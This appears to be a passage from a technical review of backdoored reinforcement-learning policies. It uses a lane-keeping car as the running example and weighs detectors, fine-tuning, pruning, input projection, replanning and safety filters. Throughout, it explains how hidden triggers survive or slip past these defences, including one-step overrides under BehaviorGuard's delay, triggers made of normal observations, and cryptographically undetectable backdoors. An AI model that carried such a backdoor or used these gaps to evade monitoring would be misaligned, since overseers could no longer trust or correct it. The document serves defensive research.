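The detector in BehaviorGuard, the defence of Yu and colleagues, needs no examples of poisoned policies. The developer records clean runs and calculates the average probability $\mu_k$ of each action $k$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_k$. When the suspect policy runs and gives action $k$ the probability $p_{t,k}$ at step $t$, the detector calculates a drift score

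$$B_t=\frac12\sum_k\Big(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\Big)^2 ,$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. It then combines the average drift over a run with the share of steps whose drift is of a rare size, and flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs. By design, about 5% of clean runs will therefore cause an alarm.

Yu and colleagues report an AUC above 0.90 in all four Atari games. They set the threshold without using any attack, and the full defence also worked against attacks that hide their effect on rewards or spread the trigger over several steps. This is better evidence of generality than most detectors have. But the detector was calibrated separately for each environment, and the policies learned online and chose from short lists of actions.

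The source of the clean runs is a weak point. Yu and colleagues assume that the defender has only the finished policy and some record of normal behaviour from limited trials or old logs. They say that a backdoor shifts a policy's behaviour slightly even when the trigger is absent. If the only logs come from the suspect policy, that shift will already be part of the "normal" baseline, and the detector won't catch the backdoor until the trigger appears. If the defender has a trustworthy policy for the same task, they could use that one instead.

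The averages also don't depend on the observation. Suppose the clean car gives full braking an average probability of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a child runs into the road and the probability rises to 0.98, that one term adds 1,152 to the drift score, even though braking is correct. Looking at a whole run dilutes such moments, but it would also dilute a single overridden step. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may need recalibrating when conditions change, and they have not yet tested attackers who deliberately keep their policy's drift low.

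### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may close some of these gaps, but cryptography limits what any of them can guarantee. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Let $f$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde f$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $T$ that runs in a reasonable amount of time,

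$$\big|\Pr[T(f)=1]-\Pr[T(\tilde f)=1]\big|\le\operatorname{negl}(n),$$

where $n$ measures the strength of the cryptography and $\operatorname{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$. In other words, the test raises an alarm almost equally often for both models, so it can do no better than guess.

Their most general result covers any model, but only when the inspector is limited to choosing inputs and observing outputs. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry the attacker's valid digital signature, the kind publishers use to sign files. An inspector who could find a triggering input by trial and error could also forge signatures, which the result assumes nobody can do efficiently.

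A stronger result holds even if the inspector has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The result covers a much narrower class of models, those that learn over *random features*. Such a model computes a fixed set of random functions of the input and trains only the weights that combine them. The proof for one standard method of this type assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Cryptographers have reason to believe it is, because an efficient solution would also solve certain problems that modern encryption relies on.

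Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". If a supplier claims to have a test that can find any backdoor in any model by querying it, either the claim is false or the test can break digital signatures. Passing an inspection therefore can never prove that an arbitrary policy has no backdoor.

The theorem shows that an attacker with enough control can build an undetectable backdoor. Other backdoors may still be detectable, and the spectral method did find an override on the running robot. The proofs concern classifiers. The signature argument probably extends to policies, which also map inputs to outputs, but the stronger result doesn't cover the networks in offline RL, whose layers are usually all trained. An inspector who has the weights of such a network might therefore notice the part that checks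 signatures. The theorem also requires the attacker to control the training or the finished model, so it doesn't apply to a contributor who uploads five false drives.

The signature construction would also be hard to use with a physical trigger, because a digital signature normally becomes invalid if a single bit changes, and two photographs of the same road sign differ in many bits. An attacker using it would probably need to write the trigger directly into the policy's input, for example through a tampered component between the camera and the policy.

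## Cleaning the model and limiting its actions in use

Inspection can't prove that a policy has no backdoor, but a developer can act as if it had one. They can retrain the policy on data they trust, filter what it observes, correct its actions while it runs, or limit the commands that reach the motors. Most of these measures don't require the developer to find the trigger first.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

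The developer of the lane-keeping car will probably fine-tune a downloaded policy anyway, to adapt it to the car's cameras. Two experiments on whether fine-tuning also removes a backdoor gave nearly opposite results.

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned the policies that nine algorithms had learned from poisoned data in four tasks. The fine-tuning used the clean records that the poisoned ones had replaced and ran for 50,000 epochs, a tenth as many as the original training. They then tested the policies with the trigger shown every 20 steps. Compared with the same test before fine-tuning, average performance rose by 3.4% in hopping, 8.1% in running and 1.2% in lane keeping, and fell by 0.9% in walking.

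These percentages don't say how much of the damage fine-tuning repaired. On the running robot, the trigger had lowered the average return from 3,847 points to 2,934. A rise of 8.1% from there is about 240 points, or roughly a quarter of the loss. The same calculation gives about 5% for hopping. (It ignores the rescaling that Gong and colleagues apply to returns, which changes these shares only slightly.)

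Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a compromised Decision Transformer for the running robot on ten clean trajectories, for a tenth of the original training. Attack success fell to about 4%, while clean-task performance stayed at about 0.92. They consider this the most effective of the five defences they tried. But they tested it on only one robot and, as in their detection experiments, used only one random seed and one extreme target action.

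The better result can't be due to more clean data, because ten trajectories of the running robot contain 10,000 steps, while Gong and colleagues used 100,000 steps for the same robot.

One possible reason is the way the backdoor entered the model. Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on clean data:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(\theta),$$

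where $\alpha$ is the size of each adjustment. A well-hidden backdoor already does well on clean data, so the gradient is small, and nothing in the data shows that the response to the trigger is wrong. In the earlier two-row example, more records of the ordinary road would leave the row for the marked sign unchanged. In a neural network the two rows share weights, so the override can still fade as the weights move. Dai and colleagues had added their backdoor to a finished policy by a short retraining, and it may have been easier to dislodge than one that the policies of Gong and colleagues learned together with the task itself.

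The type of model may matter too. A Decision Transformer only imitates actions, but many of the algorithms that Gong and colleagues tested also have a critic. The critic may keep overestimating the value of the bad action because the clean data never contains the trigger.

The measures also differ, which could account for much of the gap. Attack success does not count near misses, and Dai and colleagues note that the fine-tuned policy's output was still close to the attacker's action. Suppose the car's attacker wants full left steering, and after fine-tuning the car steers 80% of full left. With a tolerance of 5%, attack success is zero. But if sideways acceleration is proportional to steering, the car moves 4.8 metres sideways in two seconds instead of 6, which still takes it out of its lane. A measure based on return would have reflected most of the damage.

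No published experiment seems to separate these three explanations. Dai and colleagues also trained sequence models on poisoned datasets, so one could fine-tune those models and measure both attack success and return with the trigger present.

In online RL, retraining can work in one task and fail in another. Yu and colleagues retrained the Atari policies they had compromised with TrojDRL. In Space Invaders, the score with the trigger present recovered completely. In Pong, it rose only from 2.1 to 3.0, compared with 16.9 for the original policy without the trigger. Retraining also lowered the Pong score without the trigger to 7.1.

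Fine-tuning is worth doing, since the car's developer needs it for other reasons. But the developer can't tell whether it has removed an override, because both measures require the trigger. The fine-tuned policy is also a new version that needs its own audit.

### Pruning and unlearning

*Pruning* removes part of a network in the hope that the backdoor depends on that part. Dai and colleagues tried two versions on three simulated robots. One removed the neurons with the smallest weights. Removing 20% of the neurons this way left attack success at 100% and cut clean-task performance from 0.80 to 0.29.

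The other version removed the neurons whose activations differed most between clean and triggered inputs. It did better, but choosing those neurons requires triggered inputs, which a defender wouldn't normally have. Removing 1% of neurons lowered attack success from 100% to 92% and clean-task performance from 0.85 to 0.67. Removing 20% lowered attack success to 33% and clean-task performance to 0.38, which is too low for the car to be usable.

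When Dai and colleagues removed 2%, 3% or 4% of neurons, average attack success across the three robots was 66.7% each time. Pruning may have removed the backdoor completely from one robot's policy and left it intact in the other two, which would produce this average.

*Machine unlearning* is meant to remove the influence of particular records from a model without training it again from the beginning. Gong and colleagues suggest it as a defence for offline RL but didn't test it. The developer would have to know which records are false, so unlearning is mainly useful after an audit has identified the poisoned records. It can also make an attack worse, since Wang and colleagues found that a policy's response to a trigger can grow after someone deletes training data.

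PolicyCleanse, a defence for competitive games, doesn't need the records. It searches for opponent moves that make the policy fail, then trains the policy to stop reacting to them. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Plan2Cleanse* on a simulated humanoid racing an opponent to a goal. With the trigger present, the compromised policy won 34.7% of races before PolicyCleanse was applied and 39.7% after. An uncompromised policy won 47.0%.

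### Filtering the input

Bharti and colleagues proposed a defence in 2022 that leaves the weights alone and removes the trigger from the observation before the policy receives it. The developer collects clean observations and finds the few directions in which they vary most. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, the policy receives

$$\hat o=UU^{\top}o$$

instead of the observation $o$. This operation, called a projection, keeps the part of the observation that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest.

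If every clean observation lies entirely along those directions and the trigger $\delta$ is at right angles to all of them, then $UU^{\top}(o+\delta)=o$, so the projection removes the trigger and changes nothing else. Bharti and colleagues used this idea to guarantee that, with enough clean observations, the protected policy gets nearly as much reward when a trigger is present as a good policy would without one. The guarantee requires that the trigger lie outside the space of clean observations and that the policy be good when there is no trigger.

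Dai and colleagues tried this on their three robots, whose observations contain 11 or 17 sensor readings. Attack success fell from 100% to zero when they kept five or eight directions, and to between 9% and 33% when they kept ten. But clean-task performance never exceeded 16%. Estimating the directions from the whole dataset instead of ten trajectories didn't help.

The method probably discards information that the robots need, because it ranks directions by how much they vary rather than how much they matter. A walking robot that balances well rarely leans, so its lean varies little in the recordings, but the robot will fall over if its policy can't detect a lean.

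Results on Atari games conflict. Chen and colleagues found that the protected policy kept 97% of its normal score in Pong and 94% in Breakout. Yu and colleagues found that it kept only 48% in Breakout and 54% in Seaquest. In their Breakout test, the protected policy scored 221 points with the trigger and 212 without, so the projection removed the trigger's effect but also about half of the policy's skill. The teams used very different Breakout policies, which may explain part of the disagreement. Chen's normally scored 23 and Yu's 445. Chen and colleagues also reported protected scores that are identical to the last digit with and without the trigger, both for this defence and for another. This could mean that the defences removed the trigger's effect completely and the games were otherwise identical, or that the scores were copied by mistake.

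For the lane-keeping car, the main problem is the assumption that the trigger lies outside the space of clean images. A white patch pasted into a corner of the image may well do so, but a small mark on a road sign looks much like marks on other signs, and a trigger made of passing cars consists entirely of normal observations. The projection would not remove either of these two triggers.

### Replacing actions that look abnormal

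BehaviorGuard, a system by Yu and colleagues, can also intervene while the policy is running. It uses a drift score, which measures how unusual the policy's action probabilities are. If the score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs for five steps in a row, the system starts replacing the policy's actions. At each step, it has a 50% chance of substituting a *reference action*, the most common action at the same time step in the clean runs.

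The table gives average Atari scores from Yu and colleagues. The last four columns show scores with the trigger present and a defence in place. Dashes mark combinations they did not report.

| Game | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Retraining | Projection | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 309 | 221 | 571 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 752 | 429 | 952 | 783 |
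| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | – | 825 | – | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 | – | 17.9 | 18.2 |

BehaviorGuard restored the score to normal or nearly normal in all four games, and didn't lower it when the trigger was absent. It also needs little computation. After 19 minutes of calibration, running 1,000 episodes with it took 16.2 minutes, compared with 13.8 minutes without any defence and about 77 minutes with the projection of Bharti and colleagues.

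The reference action is a serious weakness outside such games because it depends on the time since the start of the run, not on the current observation. An Atari game always starts in much the same way, so the usual action at step 400 may still be sensible. For the car, step 400 is 40 seconds into a drive, and the actions taken at that point in other drives are unrelated to whether there is a bend ahead now.

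The five-step delay also limits the protection. An override that lasts one step never activates the defence. Suppose instead that the override lasts two seconds, that every step of it exceeds the drift threshold, and that the reference action happens to be the right one, straight ahead. The first four steps pass unchanged, and after that about half of the steps do. With the sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared used earlier, the car moves on average

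$$\tfrac12(3)(0.4)^2+(3\times0.4)(1.6)+\tfrac12(1.5)(1.6)^2\approx4.1\text{ metres}$$

to the side, compared with 6 metres without the defence. Even if the system replaced every action from the fifth step on, the car would move 2.2 metres, because it would keep the sideways speed it had already gained. A shorter delay would help but would cause more false alarms.

SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy, works more slowly. It needs runs in which the trigger appears, and in tests by Yu and colleagues the whole process took 10,000 episodes and almost seven hours. The retrained policy then runs at normal speed. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence that judges individual steps, used SHINE for comparison and let it collect all the steps of an episode before making its predictions. Waiting until the end of an episode is acceptable in a game, but it would leave a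 car unprotected during the drive.

SHINE had the highest scores in Breakout and Space Invaders, but it seems to depend on the kind of attack. Yu and colleagues measure recovery as

$$\frac{\text{defended score}-\text{undefended score}}{\text{normal score}-\text{undefended score}},$$

where the defended and undefended scores are with the trigger present. SHINE averaged 1.07 against standard attacks but 0.72 against an attack designed to keep rewards within their natural range. BehaviorGuard, which ignores rewards, averaged 1.05 and 1.09. Chen and colleagues also tried to use SHINE in their own tests and couldn't reproduce its published performance, even with the official code and advice from its first author. The strong results in the table therefore need more confirmation.

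### Planning around the trigger

Plan2Cleanse, the defence of Chen and colleagues, requires a simulator. Before deployment, it searches for a sequence of actions by another participant, $a^{\text{adv}}_1,\dots,a^{\text{adv}}_T$, that costs the policy as much reward as possible:

$$\max_{a^{\text{adv}}_{1:T}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\Big].$$

The search builds a tree of possible sequences and mostly explores the branches that have done the most damage so far. It needs only the policy's responses, not its weights or any clean data. For image triggers, it searches over patch positions instead.

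During use, the system checks whether the other participant's latest action is close to a trigger the search identified. If it is, the system simulates many short continuations from the current situation and carries out the action with the best predicted return. Otherwise, it doesn't interfere.

The search found a trigger in 99.7% of attempts with the racing humanoid and in 94.6% with a four-legged robot. Random search succeeded in 3.0% and 58.6% of attempts, respectively, so the four-legged robot's backdoor was fairly easy to set off by chance. In a simulated wireless network, the search found the least responsive backdoor in 73.5% of attempts, compared with 12.1% for PolicyCleanse. The search detected no triggers in uncompromised policies.

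With the trigger present, replanning raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%. An uncompromised policy won only 47.0%, so some of the gain probably came from planning itself, which can improve even an uncompromised policy. Running the planner on that policy would show how much. The four-legged robot won 31.3% of its races with replanning, compared with 40.3% with PolicyCleanse.

Each intervention with these robots required about 2,000 simulated steps (500 continuations of four steps each). In the wireless network, 50 simulated steps were enough and took 26 milliseconds. At the same speed, 2,000 steps would take about a second, or the time the car's controller takes for ten steps. The comparison is rough because simulators differ in speed and a computer can run many continuations at once.

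Four steps would also be too short a horizon for the car. Suppose it has 85 centimetres of free space on each side within its lane. At full override it moves only 24 centimetres in four steps, so it stays in its lane and earns the full reward. The planner would therefore score swerving and driving straight equally. It would have to plan about eight steps ahead for the swerve to lower the reward. An override that takes the car down an exit lane might never lower the reward, although Chen and colleagues point out that a developer can define other outcomes to search for.

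Dai and colleagues tested the projection on offline RL policies, where it ruined normal performance. Nobody seems to have tested BehaviorGuard, Plan2Cleanse or SHINE on such policies. The published tests of BehaviorGuard and Plan2Cleanse used attacks on online RL and on competitive games. The policies closest to offline RL are the racing policies of Chen and colleagues, which learned by imitating both winning and losing trajectories, much as behaviour cloning does. Yu and colleagues list extending their action correction to continuous actions as future work, and the car's steering is a continuous action.

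### Limits that don't depend on the policy

The developer can also accept that the policy may choose any action and restrict what the car does with it. These restrictions work the same way whether an override, an adversarial sticker or an ordinary mistake caused the action. No published experiment seems to have measured how much they reduce the harm from an override in an offline RL policy, so the following analysis is based on the car's mechanics.

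A *cap* sets a maximum for speed, force or steering. For steering, a single fixed angle doesn't work. A car with wheelbase $L$ (the distance between its axles) that travels at speed $v$ with its front wheels turned by an angle $\varphi$ accelerates sideways at roughly

$$a=\frac{v^2\tan\varphi}{L}.$$

For a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared corresponds to a steering angle of 19 degrees at 5 metres per second but only 1.2 degrees at 20 metres per second. A fixed cap on the angle that allows the car to turn at a junction would therefore permit any swerve on a motorway. The system should instead cap the sideways acceleration and calculate the maximum steering angle from the current speed. Capping speed also helps, because halving the speed reduces the sideways acceleration at a given steering angle to a quarter.

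Even a good cap only slows the swerve. If the car has a margin $m$ on each side, it leaves its lane after

$$t=\sqrt{2m/a}.$$

If sideways acceleration is limited to 3 metres per second squared, a triggered policy can still move a car across a margin of 85 centimetres in 0.75 seconds. With a limit of 1 metre per second squared, this takes 1.3 seconds. The developer can't reduce the limit much further, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second already needs 1 metre per second squared to follow a bend with a radius of 400 metres. Similarly, a cap on gripping force can prevent a robot arm from crushing an object, but not from dropping it.

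A *safety filter* judges an action by its likely consequences. It calculates a set $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(o)$ of actions that would keep the car in a lane and at a safe distance from other vehicles, and then carries out the permitted action closest to the policy's choice:

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(o)}\|a-\pi(o)\| .$$

RL researchers call this idea shielding, and Yu and colleagues cite it as an inspiration for BehaviorGuard. For the car, the filter could reject full left steering on a straight road but allow it at a junction. The filter needs reliable information about lanes and traffic, preferably from sensors and software independent of the policy. If a tampered component between the camera and the policy also supplies the filter, an attacker could feed false data to both.

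The developer has to decide what the filter does when it has no good option. If it always brakes hard, an attacker may only need a trigger that makes the policy propose something unacceptable, and the filter will stop the car in moving traffic.

A *second policy from a separate source* can expose an override that the filter classifies as safe. Both policies receive the same observation, and the system slows down or alerts the driver when their actions differ by more than a threshold. The second policy must not share training data or pretrained weights with the first, or it may contain the same override. Two policies with different names could easily have been trained on the same public dataset.

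Suppose clean policies usually differ by about 0.05, on a scale where straight is 0 and full left is 1, and a difference above 0.2 sets off an alarm. If one policy steers straight and the other steers full left, the alarm goes off immediately, but steering 12% left doesn't set it off. Adding up the signed differences over time would help catch the smaller error. If the differences between clean policies are independent and equally likely to be left or right, they typically add up to about $0.05\sqrt{20}\approx0.22$ over 20 steps, while a constant 0.12 adds up to 2.4. In practice, differences between clean policies persist from one step to the next, so the gap would be smaller. The comparison shows only that one of the policies is wrong, so the car needs a safe way to continue until somebody knows which.

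*Human takeover* works only if the person has enough time to react. A driver who needs two seconds to notice a problem and take the wheel can't prevent a swerve that leaves the lane in 0.75 or 1.3 seconds. The driver can correct a wrong turn if they are paying attention and the wheel and brakes work regardless of the policy's output. An empty robotaxi or a warehouse robot at night may have nobody close enough to intervene.

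The table applies these limits to four overrides on a motorway, with the exit lane again on the left.

| Override | Cap on acceleration | Safety filter | Independent second policy | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full left beside a lorry | Slows the swerve | Blocks it if it detects the lorry or the lane edge | Disagrees at once | Probably reacts too late |
| Full braking on a clear road | Allows it, because emergencies require full braking | Blocks it only if it can confirm that the road ahead is clear | Disagrees at once | Probably reacts too late |
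| Gentle steering into the exit lane | Allows it | Allows it, because the car stays between lane markings | Disagrees, but perhaps by too little for an alarm | Can return to the route later |
| Driving past the intended exit | Allows it | Allows it | Disagrees only if it knows the route | Can return to the route later |

The exit lane is the hardest case for automatic limits, because each action is one that a good driver might take. A filter could catch it by comparing the car's position with the planned route, but an attacker who can alter the route could then misdirect the car without tampering with the policy. Sudden braking is also hard to limit, because it can save a child in one situation and cause a rear-end collision in another. Any limit strict enough to prevent the collision requires certainty that the road ahead is empty.
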